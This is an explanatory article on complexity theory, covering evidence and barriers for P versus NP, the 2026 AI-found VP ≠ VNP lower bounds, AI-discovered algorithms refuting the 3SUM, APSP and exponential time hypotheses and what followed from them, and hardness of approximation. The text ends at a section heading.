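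The record of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm is more impressive because it covers tens of thousands of equivalent problems, though by less than one might expect from their number. Engineers, biologists and logicians used different tools on their own NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would have yielded one for all the others. But reductions make these problems versions of one another, so they are far from independent tests.

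Approximation gives better evidence that P ≠ NP. For several optimization problems, a known fast algorithm achieves a guarantee that no fast algorithm can improve on unless P = NP. Researchers designing algorithms and researchers proving hardness arrived at the same thresholds, often by unrelated methods. If P = NP, it is hard to explain why progress on the algorithms repeatedly stopped at exactly those thresholds.

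P = NP would also make many apparently harder problems easy. One example is deciding whether there is a smaller circuit that agrees with a given circuit on every input. A candidate circuit is not obviously quick to check, because there are exponentially many inputs. If P = NP, a program could do the check in polynomial time, which would put the whole question in NP and therefore in P. The same step works for questions with any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". These questions make up the polynomial hierarchy, so P = NP would collapse the whole hierarchy into P. Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that even polynomial-size circuits for NP-complete problems would collapse it to its second level.

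Nobody has proved that a collapse is impossible, though. Researchers find it implausible largely because they have also failed to find fast algorithms for the higher levels. Complexity classes have also turned out to be equal when few expected it. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved, contrary to what most of their colleagues believed, that a program with very little memory can check evidence that a network has *no* path between two points, as well as evidence that it has one.

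### Three barriers to a proof

*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) lists three theorems that rule out families of proof techniques for P versus NP. The theorems apply no matter who writes the proof, so an AI system also needs a technique outside those families.

Relativization dates from 1975, when Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied programs with an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. An oracle for the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory makes P and NP equal, because it already does everything that guessing could add. P and NP can differ with an oracle that hides at most one marked item among 2^n, because an item is easy to check but may take about 2^n queries to find. The diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem only runs other programs and reverses their answers, so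 it works with any oracle. A proof of P ≠ NP that did only this would also hold for the oracle that makes them equal, which is impossible. A successful proof must therefore use some fact about computation that fails when programs have an oracle.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural proofs barrier in 1994. To show that a function needs large Boolean circuits, researchers usually look for a property that the function has and that no function with small circuits has. In the proofs known at the time, a large share of all functions had the property, and a program could test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values, which has 2^n entries for n input bits. Such a test would distinguish random functions from those with small circuits. But cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute functions that no test this fast can tell from random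 ones, and if they are right, no proof of this type can succeed. The barrier depends on that belief, but refuting the ETH would not by itself remove it, because the barrier needs only functions that take time 2^(n^c) to tell from random ones, for some c above 0.

Around 1990 researchers found proofs that do not relativize. They turned a formula into a polynomial by letting its true-or-false variables take values from a larger range of numbers, then used facts about polynomials, such as that two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described a limit on this method, called algebrization. They gave programs a stronger oracle, which also evaluates a low-degree polynomial that matches the black box on zeros and ones. The proofs from around 1990 still work with such oracles, but some make P and NP equal and others make them differ, so turning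 formulas into polynomials is not enough to settle the question either.

### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. This is the closest result to P ≠ NP so far. It concerns two ways of turning an n × n matrix into a single number, the permanent and the determinant. Both use the n! products that take one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. For the 3 × 3 matrix with the entries 1 to 9 in order, the permanent is 450 and the determinant is 0 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

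The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute because they keep its value the same when a multiple of one row is added to another. A program can therefore clear all the entries below the diagonal and multiply the entries on the diagonal, which takes about n³ steps. Adding a multiple of one row to another can change the permanent, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2^n steps. For n = 50, the determinant takes about 125,000 steps and the permanent about 10^15.

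If each row of a matrix stands for a worker and each column for a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Leslie Valiant showed that computing the permanent of matrices of zeros and ones is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

In 1979 Valiant defined algebraic counterparts of P and NP. VP contains the families of polynomials of polynomially bounded degree that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits can compute. VNP contains the families formed by summing an easily computed polynomial over all 0-or-1 settings of some extra variables. The sum can have exponentially many terms, much as a problem in NP can have exponentially many candidate solutions. The determinant is in VP and the permanent is in VNP. According to *Meta-Mathematics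 of Algebraic Complexity* (2026), Valiant also proved that, over most fields, every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of a polynomial-size matrix of variables and constants. Over those fields, the classes therefore differ exactly when the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

Before November, researchers had proved this only for restricted circuits, such as those with a fixed number of layers. For unrestricted circuits, the best bound was on the order of n² log n operations. It had stood for more than 40 years, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026).

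### What the two proofs show

Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent need size exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), and OpenAI proved exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". Both bounds outgrow every polynomial, but slowly. Anthropic's is roughly n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, Anthropic's bound would pass n^10 only at n = 2^1000, and OpenAI's only at n = 2^10,000. For n = 1,000, Anthropic's formula would give about 3 million operations, only about three times the number of entries in the matrix. The known methods take about 2^n steps, so even for arithmetic circuits there is a huge gap between them and what these bounds rule out.

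The lower bound on the permanent fails over fields of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0, so separating VP from VNP there requires a different polynomial. Aaronson wrote that the lower bounds exclude these fields because plus and minus are the same there, which makes the permanent equal to the determinant. His statement is consistent with Anthropic's paper, titled *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, and with Zhou (2026), *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, which also states the separation for every field. One polynomial that can separate the classes in characteristic 2 adds up products along the round trips that visit every point of a network once, and OpenAI released a lower bound for it on 24 November.

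The proofs also answer an older question about how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix, changing the sign of the top-right entry turns the determinant into the permanent. A 3 × 3 permanent requires a 7 × 7 determinant, and the best general construction for an n × n permanent uses a determinant with 2^n − 1 rows. Anthropic's bound on circuits implies that the number of rows must grow faster than any polynomial in n. Proving this was the first target of geometric complexity theory, a program that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in 2001 with the eventual aim of proving P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of that program's algebraic geometry. The proof has two cases, one settled by comparing the ranks of matrices and the other by diagonalization.

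Aaronson thinks diagonalization should let the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, which applies to arguments based on an easily tested property that many functions share. A diagonal argument instead constructs one particular object that differs from everything a small circuit can compute, and it needs no test that would also apply to random functions. However, Aaronson could not yet explain how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of relativization.

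### Why this does not settle P versus NP

Like the lower bound for matrix multiplication, these bounds apply only to arithmetic circuits. An ordinary program can do more with numbers than add and multiply them, and that might help with the permanent. Computational Complexity gives an example of how much the algebraic and logical settings can differ. Deciding whether a simple two-layer logical circuit can ever output "true" is NP-complete, but a program that tries random numbers can easily decide whether an arithmetic circuit for a polynomial of moderate degree ever outputs anything but zero. Such a polynomial, if it is nonzero, is rarely zero at a random point.

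The known implications go from Boolean lower bounds to algebraic ones. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that if certain counting problems need Boolean circuits of more than polynomial size, then a version of VP ≠ VNP follows in which circuits may use only the constants 1 and −1. That is why many researchers expected the algebraic statement to be easier to prove.

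The permanent is also a counting problem, while NP is about whether at least one solution exists. Counting solutions and deciding whether one exists can differ greatly in difficulty. A program can decide in polynomial time whether every worker can have a different job, but nobody knows how to count the possible assignments that quickly. So even a proof that no program of any kind can compute the permanent in polynomial time would leave P versus NP open.

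### How near is an answer?

Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the ETH, and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. These figures don't estimate when a proof will come. On 24 November he raised the possibility that one would follow soon, but would not guess whether it would take a day or a year.

Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. In June, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he argued that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. The results of October and November have greatly weakened that argument. His other reason has held up better. The day after VP ≠ VNP was released, he wrote that it gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. In December he added that nobody understands why neural networks are as capable as they are, and a proof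 would have to cover them too.

A reader of that post replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and compared the problem with Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres, which also required ruling out every possible arrangement and which people eventually proved. The comparison shows that a statement can be proved despite having infinitely many cases, but Kepler's conjecture had no known barriers like the three above. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, citing New Scientist, that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the algebraic result went far beyond earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP would still need new ones.

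One public attempt to find them began on 22 November, when the design-tool company Brilliant started pequalnp.com, where AI agents work on both possible answers and Lean checks their proofs. Maier reports that after about 20 hours the site had 117 agents, 457 checked lemmas and five refuted claims. A typical lemma shows that, in a smallest possible circuit, one kind of internal wire can feed at most two gates. Many others are formal versions of known results. One group of agents tests each new approach against the three barriers, but no human complexity theorist was listed as a reviewer. The search for a fast algorithm had produced three refuted claims and nothing that passed the checker. Maier suggests ignoring the number of lemmas and watching for a result that complexity theorists would recognize as new, such as a better lower bound for some type of circuit.

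A long run of failures by AI systems would be hard to interpret. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch asks whether ten years without an AI solution would show that a problem needs new techniques, and answers "Probably not". AI systems may not have tried every combination of known ideas by then, and the companies that run them may have stopped paying for the attempt.

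## Which hardness assumptions have AI-found algorithms refuted?

Fine-grained complexity is the study of the exact exponents in running times, whereas P versus NP concerns only whether a running time is polynomial. The exponent matters to anyone looking for a faster algorithm. On a million items, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10^12 of them, and one that takes n^1.5 needs 10^9. Researchers can rarely prove that an exponent is the best possible, so they assumed that nobody could improve the known algorithms for a few well-studied problems by much, and used reductions to derive lower bounds for many other problems. In October 2026 AI systems found algorithms that refuted four of these assumptions. The algorithms have no practical use, but hundreds of published lower bounds depended on the assumptions.

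### Four assumptions and what rested on them

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers, takes each number a in turn, and looks for two others that add up to −a. Each search starts with the smallest and the largest numbers, moves up from the smallest if the sum is too low, and moves down from the largest if it is too high. A search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n². The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0.

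Many lower bounds in geometry came from the 3SUM hypothesis. To decide whether three numbers from a list add up to zero, a program can replace each number a with the point (a, a³) and check whether three of the points lie on a line. For example, −3, 1 and 2 become (−3, −27), (1, 1) and (2, 8), which lie on a line of slope 7. An n^1.9 algorithm for finding three points on a line would therefore have solved 3SUM in about n^1.9 steps.

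All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points of a network. The standard method checks, for each pair of points, whether a detour through any third point is shorter. For n points, that takes about n³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 points. The APSP hypothesis was that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(3−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0. Many problems are equivalent to APSP, so a faster algorithm for any of them speeds up all the others. One of these problems is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules.

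The other two assumptions concern satisfiability. The fastest known algorithms for 3-SAT took about 1.328^n steps, or 1.307^n with random choices, according to Gaspers's 2019 lecture slides, *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some c above 0. Under the ETH, researchers could perhaps reduce 1.307 to 1.2 or 1.01, but could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about k-SAT, in which each clause has up to k parts. It was the assumption that, as k grows, the best possible running time approaches 2^n, the time needed to try every assignment.

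Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists some of the consequences. If the ETH were true, finding the largest clique among n dots would take time exponential in n, and finding a clique of k dots would take n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The SETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than comparing all pairs in the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether a list of vectors of zeros and ones contains two that never have a 1 in the same position.

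The reduction from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors shows how an assumption about exponential time can limit how fast a problem in P can be solved. Suppose a formula has 40 variables, split into two halves of 20. Each half has 2^20, or about a million, assignments. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already satisfies that clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors, one from each half, have no 1 in the same position exactly when the two assignments together satisfy every clause. Comparing all pairs takes 2^40 steps. An algorithm that handled N vectors in N^1.9 steps would take 2^38. For n variables it would take 2^(0.95n) steps, whatever the maximum clause length k, which the SETH ruled out.

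In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used a similar reduction for edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The standard method fills in an n × n table. Their result implies that if the SETH holds, no algorithm can compute edit distance in n^(2−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0.

The main evidence for all these assumptions was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes written about two years earlier on why researchers believed the assumptions. Gasarch wanted a theorem for 3SUM, APSP and the ETH like the one that proves satisfiability is NP-complete, but doubted one was possible. Only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM.

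Researchers had also proved lower bounds in restricted models. For example, 3SUM takes on the order of n² steps if an algorithm can learn about the numbers only by testing whether expressions in at most three of them, such as a + b + c, are positive, negative or zero. The algorithms that refuted the hypothesis also use the numbers' digits or remainders, so this bound does not apply to them.

### Computing only the entries that matter

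The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were the first to be refuted, in the first half of October. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered and that they then simplified and extended. For whole numbers of polynomial size, it solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995). Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

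The algorithm relies on reductions, published by other researchers as evidence of hardness, that turn both 3SUM and APSP into a problem about sets. Given two families of N sets, all drawn from the same D elements, and a list of pairs with one set from each family, the task is to find which pairs share an element. If one matrix has a row of zeros and ones marking the elements of each set in the first family, and another has a similar column for each set in the second, their product gives the number of shared elements for every pair. Solving the problem requires only about N²/√D of the product's N² entries.

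Before October, a program could either compute each of those entries separately, in about N²√D steps in total, or compute the whole product with a fast method for thin matrices, in slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one per entry of the full product. With N = 10^18, D = 10 and no constant factors, the three methods take 3.2 × 10^36, just over 10^36 and 0.86 × 10^36 steps.

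The saving comes from a method for thin matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. It applies an identity with ten multiplications, due to Arnold Schönhage, recursively to blocks, as Strassen's method does with seven. The new algorithm skips the many intermediate results that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with a better-known identity and failed. Skipping unneeded entries saves too little in most fast multiplication methods, but Schönhage's identity has enough zeros in the right places. Multiplying whole matrices faster would not have been enough, because even an exponent of 2 would only have matched the old n² running time for this route to 3SUM.

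Because so many problems reduce to APSP or 3SUM, the algorithm sped up many of them at once. For example, tree edit distance now takes O(n^2.9995) steps when the edit weights are whole numbers of polynomial size. However, a reduction transfers a fast algorithm in only one direction. The translation of numbers into points on a curve shows that finding three points on a line is at least as hard as 3SUM. Now that 3SUM is easier, the translation no longer supports an n² lower bound for the geometric problem, but it does not provide a faster algorithm for that problem.

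### Addition without carrying

Within days, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter proof with weaker exponents. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain.

The algorithm uses the fact that adding two binary numbers involves no carrying if they have no 1 in the same position. For example, 5 and 10 are 0101 and 1010 in binary, and their sum, 1111, has the 1s of both. For such pairs, checking whether a + b = c means checking whether the positions of the 1s in a and b are disjoint and together make up the positions of the 1s in c. Most pairs do involve carrying, so the algorithm scrambles all the numbers many times, multiplying and shifting them modulo a random prime in a way that preserves correct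 sums. Any given solution is then likely to involve no carrying in at least one round.

The algorithm finds the pairs that make up a given target by counting and subtracting. Suppose two lists each contain 1 (binary 01) and 2 (binary 10), and the target is 3 (binary 11). All four pairs have their 1s within the target's two positions. The pair 1 and 1 uses only the right position, and the pair 2 and 2 only the left. Subtracting these leaves two pairs that cover both positions, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. For longer numbers, the algorithm adds and subtracts such counts over all subsets of the target's positions. Different targets share many small subsets, so it computes the counts for those once and handles only the larger subsets separately for each target. This brings the total work below n² by a small power of n.

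The method also refuted the k-SUM hypothesis for odd k, which says that finding k numbers among n that add up to zero takes about n^(k/2) steps, with k/2 rounded up. For five numbers, that is n³. Five numbers can be split into a pair, a single number and another pair, so the problem becomes 3SUM with lists of length n², n and n². Chan and colleagues adapted their algorithm to such uneven lists and brought the running time below n³. The same approach works for every larger odd k. Their result does not cover even k, such as the n² assumption for four numbers.

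### How the 3-SAT algorithm works

On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, up to a polynomial factor. Since √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which refutes both the ETH and the SETH. Anthropic published an independent algorithm with the same bound a day later. *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Both algorithms have Lean proofs, though OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the ETH.

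OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in the main text, which is slightly slower than the headline bound, using a formula with two clauses:

(x or y) and (y or z)

Five of the eight assignments satisfy it. Four have y true, and the fifth has y false and both x and z true. The algorithm counts these assignments, which also shows whether any exist.

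It first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (x or y) becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Similarly, (y or z) becomes y + z − yz. The product of these two expressions is 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise, so summing it over all eight assignments gives 5.

If the two clauses shared no variables, a program could count the solutions of each separately and multiply the results. For a formula whose 100 variables split into two halves of 50 with no shared variables, this means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Here both clauses contain y, which prevents this, so the algorithm replaces y in the second clause only with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number it can choose.

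With T = 0 the formula is the original one. With T = 1 the second clause becomes (z or z), which no longer mentions y, so the formula splits into two parts. The part with x and y has three solutions and the part with z has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T the total does not count anything, but it always equals 5 − 2T. The program is not given this expression in advance, only the fact that the total lies on a straight line. From the value at T = 1, which is 3, and the slope there, which is −2, it can calculate the value at T = 0, which is 5.

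On a large formula the total is a polynomial of higher degree in T, so the program needs the polynomial's value and derivatives at several choices of T. No single choice of T removes every link in a tangled formula. The algorithm therefore divides the variables into groups and lets a clause depend on other groups only through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. Once the program fixes all the summaries, the groups are independent and it can count each one separately.

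The program has to try all the assignments within each group, go through all combinations of summary values, and compute the slopes. The slopes take a lot of time to compute because they bring back the removed links. In the example, the mixture changes at the rate z − y, which involves both parts of the formula again. Smaller groups are quicker to search but need more summaries. OpenAI's construction keeps the time for all three tasks low by using a number of groups that grows like √log n / (log log n)². As n grows, each group contains a shrinking fraction of the n variables, and the exponent in the running time is also a shrinking fraction of n.

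All this requires each variable to occur in at most three clauses. A standard technique first splits a general formula into many formulas with fewer clauses. The program then replaces any variable that still occurs too often with several copies, and adds clauses that force the copies to agree.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) outlines Anthropic's algorithm, which does not use T. The algorithm groups the clauses into K clusters, each with a table of numbers, and every two clusters share some bits. It must multiply one entry from each table and add up the products over all settings of the shared bits. To do this, it rewrites the condition that shared bits must agree as a sum of terms, some with minus signs, that each take less computation. It then merges clusters and repeats the step. Each level of this recursion squares the number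 of clusters the algorithm can handle, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent by 1/√2. The exponent therefore falls like 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the bound.

The tables can hold any whole numbers, not just zeros and ones. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) uses this in a protocol where a powerful computer proves to a weaker one how many solutions a formula has. For formulas with few clauses per variable, this reduces the powerful computer's work from about 2^n steps to 2^(O(n/√log n)) and leaves the weaker one's work unchanged.

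Others have since simplified the argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a shorter proof within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with a self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but describe the main ideas as their own.

### At what size would the new algorithms win?

If all constant factors were 1, the new 3SUM algorithm would be faster than the textbook method by a factor of n^0.0008, which saves 1.1% of the running time on a million numbers. The factor reaches two only at n = 2^1250, or about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For shortest paths, the factor is n^0.0005, which saves 0.35% on 1,000 towns and reaches two at n = 2^2000. The real constants are much larger than 1, so these are galactic algorithms, meaning they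 are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

The 3-SAT algorithm needs even larger inputs. For n = 2^64 variables, the base-2 logarithm of n is 64, its square root is 8 and the logarithm of 64 is 6. With the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is 6/8 × n, or 0.75n. This is better than trying every assignment, which has exponent n, but worse than an existing randomized algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps and so has exponent 0.39n. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does, Dias and Lima find that the new bound beats trying every assignment only above 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, and only above 10^3517 if it is 10.

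The real constant is far larger. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the original paper's settings to calculate the input size below which the algorithm just tries every assignment. The version in the main text does this on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The faster version, in an appendix, does it below 2^131071 variables and clauses, and may be no faster than exhaustive search even above that size. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima show that the proof guarantees no speedup until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

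Anthropic's algorithm does better, but not by enough to be usable. Majdoddin, who worked with Claude, compared it with the best earlier algorithms for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. It originally beat them only above 2^33858 clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lowered that threshold to about 2^420. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin still estimates a threshold of 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Majdoddin also argues that better constants will not make the algorithm practical, because no algorithm built the same way can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

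### Which lower bounds fell with the assumptions?

Some lower bounds that rested on the ETH are now known to be false, though others may still hold without it. The search for a large clique in a graph with n vertices translates into a formula with one variable per vertex and extra variables, proportional in number to n, that count the chosen vertices. The new algorithm solves that formula in less than exponential time, so the exponential lower bound for clique was wrong. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among the other problems that can be solved faster this way. Majdoddin observes that the refutation also disproves a hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible in formulas with few clauses per variable.

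Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time less than exponential in k, but other researchers showed that no such algorithm exists if the ETH is true. Refuting the ETH removed that obstacle but did not supply an algorithm, because the known translations into 3-SAT produced formulas that were too large relative to k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a translation with smaller formulas and proves the conjecture.

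The new algorithms don't speed up the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for these problems still take roughly 2^n and 2^(n/2) steps, respectively. Both problems reduce to 3-SAT, but the resulting formulas have too many variables for the new algorithms to help. Encoding the order of n cities takes about n log n variables, which makes the exponent in the new bound about n × √log n × log log n, which is more than n. Fortnow notes that speeding up every problem in NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The new algorithms take far more steps than that.

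Edit distance and orthogonal vectors still have conditional lower bounds. Backurs and Indyk's proof needs only a weaker assumption than the SETH, namely that no algorithm solves every formula with n variables and m clauses of any length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in m. The new algorithms need clauses of bounded length, so this assumption remains open. The reduction to orthogonal vectors works for long clauses too, so the assumption still rules out algorithms that take N^(2−ε) steps times a polynomial in the length of the vectors. The stronger claim for vectors only slightly longer than log N has lost its support.

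### Replacement hypotheses

Most of the other ETH-based bounds also survive in a slightly weaker form if a weaker assumption holds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the "Weak ETH". The Weak ETH assumes that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0, which would rule out 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they divide the exponent by roughly √log n, which grows more slowly than any power of n.

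For many problems, the lower bound changes little. One example is finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network drawn without crossing lines. The ETH implied that the exponent of the running time could not grow more slowly than √n, and the weaker hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. However, the new bounds do not capture logarithmic factors. For one version of the clique problem with a k × k layout, the ETH implied an exponent at least on the order of k log k, while the weaker hypothesis rules out only exponents of the form k^c with c < 1. Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis to preserve bounds of this kind.

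Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM takes about n^1.5 steps and APSP about n^2.5, at least until an AI system finds something faster. Nobody has a particular reason to think progress would stop at those exponents.

The evidence for the Weak ETH is not much better. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which uses the Weak ETH for some of its lower bounds, notes that theorists still disagree about whether the assumption is reasonable. Majdoddin proved that one class of algorithms similar to Anthropic's can never get the running time down to 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, but this result, like the 2.3078 barrier for matrix multiplication, limits only one kind of method.

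Other researchers are looking for lower bounds that do not depend on the difficulty of 3-SAT in this way. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) starts from an older assumption, that no algorithm finds cliques of k dots in time f(k) × n^c, where f can be any function but c must be the same for every k. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) proves lower bounds for orthogonal vectors and a problem related to clique without any assumptions. These bounds hold only for circuits with a fixed number of layers, so an ordinary program might still be faster.

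## When is even an approximate answer hard to find?

The lower bounds so far concern exact answers, but a delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the shortest. An approximation algorithm may run in polynomial time even when finding the exact answer is NP-hard. For some NP-hard problems, a fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer, while for others, achieving even a very weak guarantee is NP-hard. For a large family in between, the limit depended on an assumption called the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026.

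### From within 1% to almost nothing

An algorithm's approximation ratio is a bound on how far its answer can be from the best possible value on any input. A ratio of 0.9 means that the answer is always at least 90% of the best when the goal is the largest value, and a ratio of 2 means that it is never more than twice the best when the goal is the smallest.

The knapsack problem is among the easier ones to approximate. Each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the greatest total value under a weight limit. A program can solve it exactly by tabulating the smallest weight needed to reach each total value, which is quick if the values are small whole numbers. To get within 1% of the best value for 100 items, the program rescales the values so that the largest is 10,000 and rounds them all down. Each item loses less than one unit of value, so a packing loses less than 100. The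 best packing is worth at least 10,000 (assuming that every item fits on its own), so the loss is under 1%. The table covers 100 items and about a million possible totals, so filling it takes about 10^8 steps. In general, getting within a fraction ε of the best value for n items takes about n³/ε steps.

The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of dots in a network that touches every line. A program can pick any line with neither end chosen, choose both ends, and repeat until no such line remains. These lines share no ends, so every cover needs at least one dot for each of them. The program chooses two for each, so its cover is at most twice the smallest size. No known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a cover within a fixed factor below 2 of the smallest size.

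The set cover problem is to choose as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain all n elements. The greedy method repeatedly takes the set that contains the most uncovered elements. If the best solution uses k sets, one of them contains at least 1/k of the uncovered elements, so each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of them uncovered. The greedy method therefore covers everything after about k × ln n rounds, using at most about ln n times as many sets as the best solution. For a million elements, ln n is 13.8. Irit Dinur and David Steurer showed in 2014 that improving on the ln n ratio by any constant factor is NP-hard.

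The size of a network's largest clique is hard to approximate even roughly. In 2006 David Zuckerman, building on work by Johan Håstad, proved that for every ε above 0 it is NP-hard to tell networks of n dots with a clique of n^(1−ε) dots from those whose largest clique has n^ε. With a million dots and ε = 1/6, those sizes would be 100,000 and 10.

### How a gap makes approximation hard

The reductions that prove a problem NP-complete usually do not show that it is hard to approximate. Cook's reduction encodes a computation as a formula. Even if the formula is unsatisfiable, an assignment that describes a computation with one illegal step can satisfy nearly all the clauses. An algorithm that satisfies 99.9% of the clauses would therefore not determine whether all of them can be satisfied.

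The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 removes this obstacle. It guarantees that every yes-answer to a problem in NP has evidence of polynomial length that a program can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The program always accepts correct evidence. If the true answer is no, it rejects any evidence with probability at least one half.

Each random choice of bits defines a small test, and a program can write all the tests as one 3-SAT formula. Suppose each test becomes ten clauses. If the answer is yes, some assignment satisfies every clause. If the answer is no, every assignment fails at least half the tests and so violates at least 5% of the clauses. A polynomial-time algorithm that always satisfied more than 95% as many clauses as the best assignment could therefore tell the two cases apart, and P would equal NP. The 95% figure depends on the details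 of the checker, but the theorem guarantees that some constant below 100% works.

Reductions can transfer the gap to other problems. In the translation from 3-SAT to clique, the largest clique has exactly as many dots as the number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. A satisfiable formula with 1,000 clauses therefore gives a clique of 1,000 dots, while a formula with at most 950 clauses satisfiable at once gives at most 950. A program can then widen the gap by building a new network whose dots are pairs of old dots, with two pairs joined if the old dots in each position are joined or identical. This squares the size of the largest clique, so the ratio between the two cases falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Repeating the step gives 0.81, 0.66 and 0.44, and eventually a ratio below any positive constant, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a constant fraction of the largest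 clique unless P = NP.

### Max-3-SAT and the random assignment

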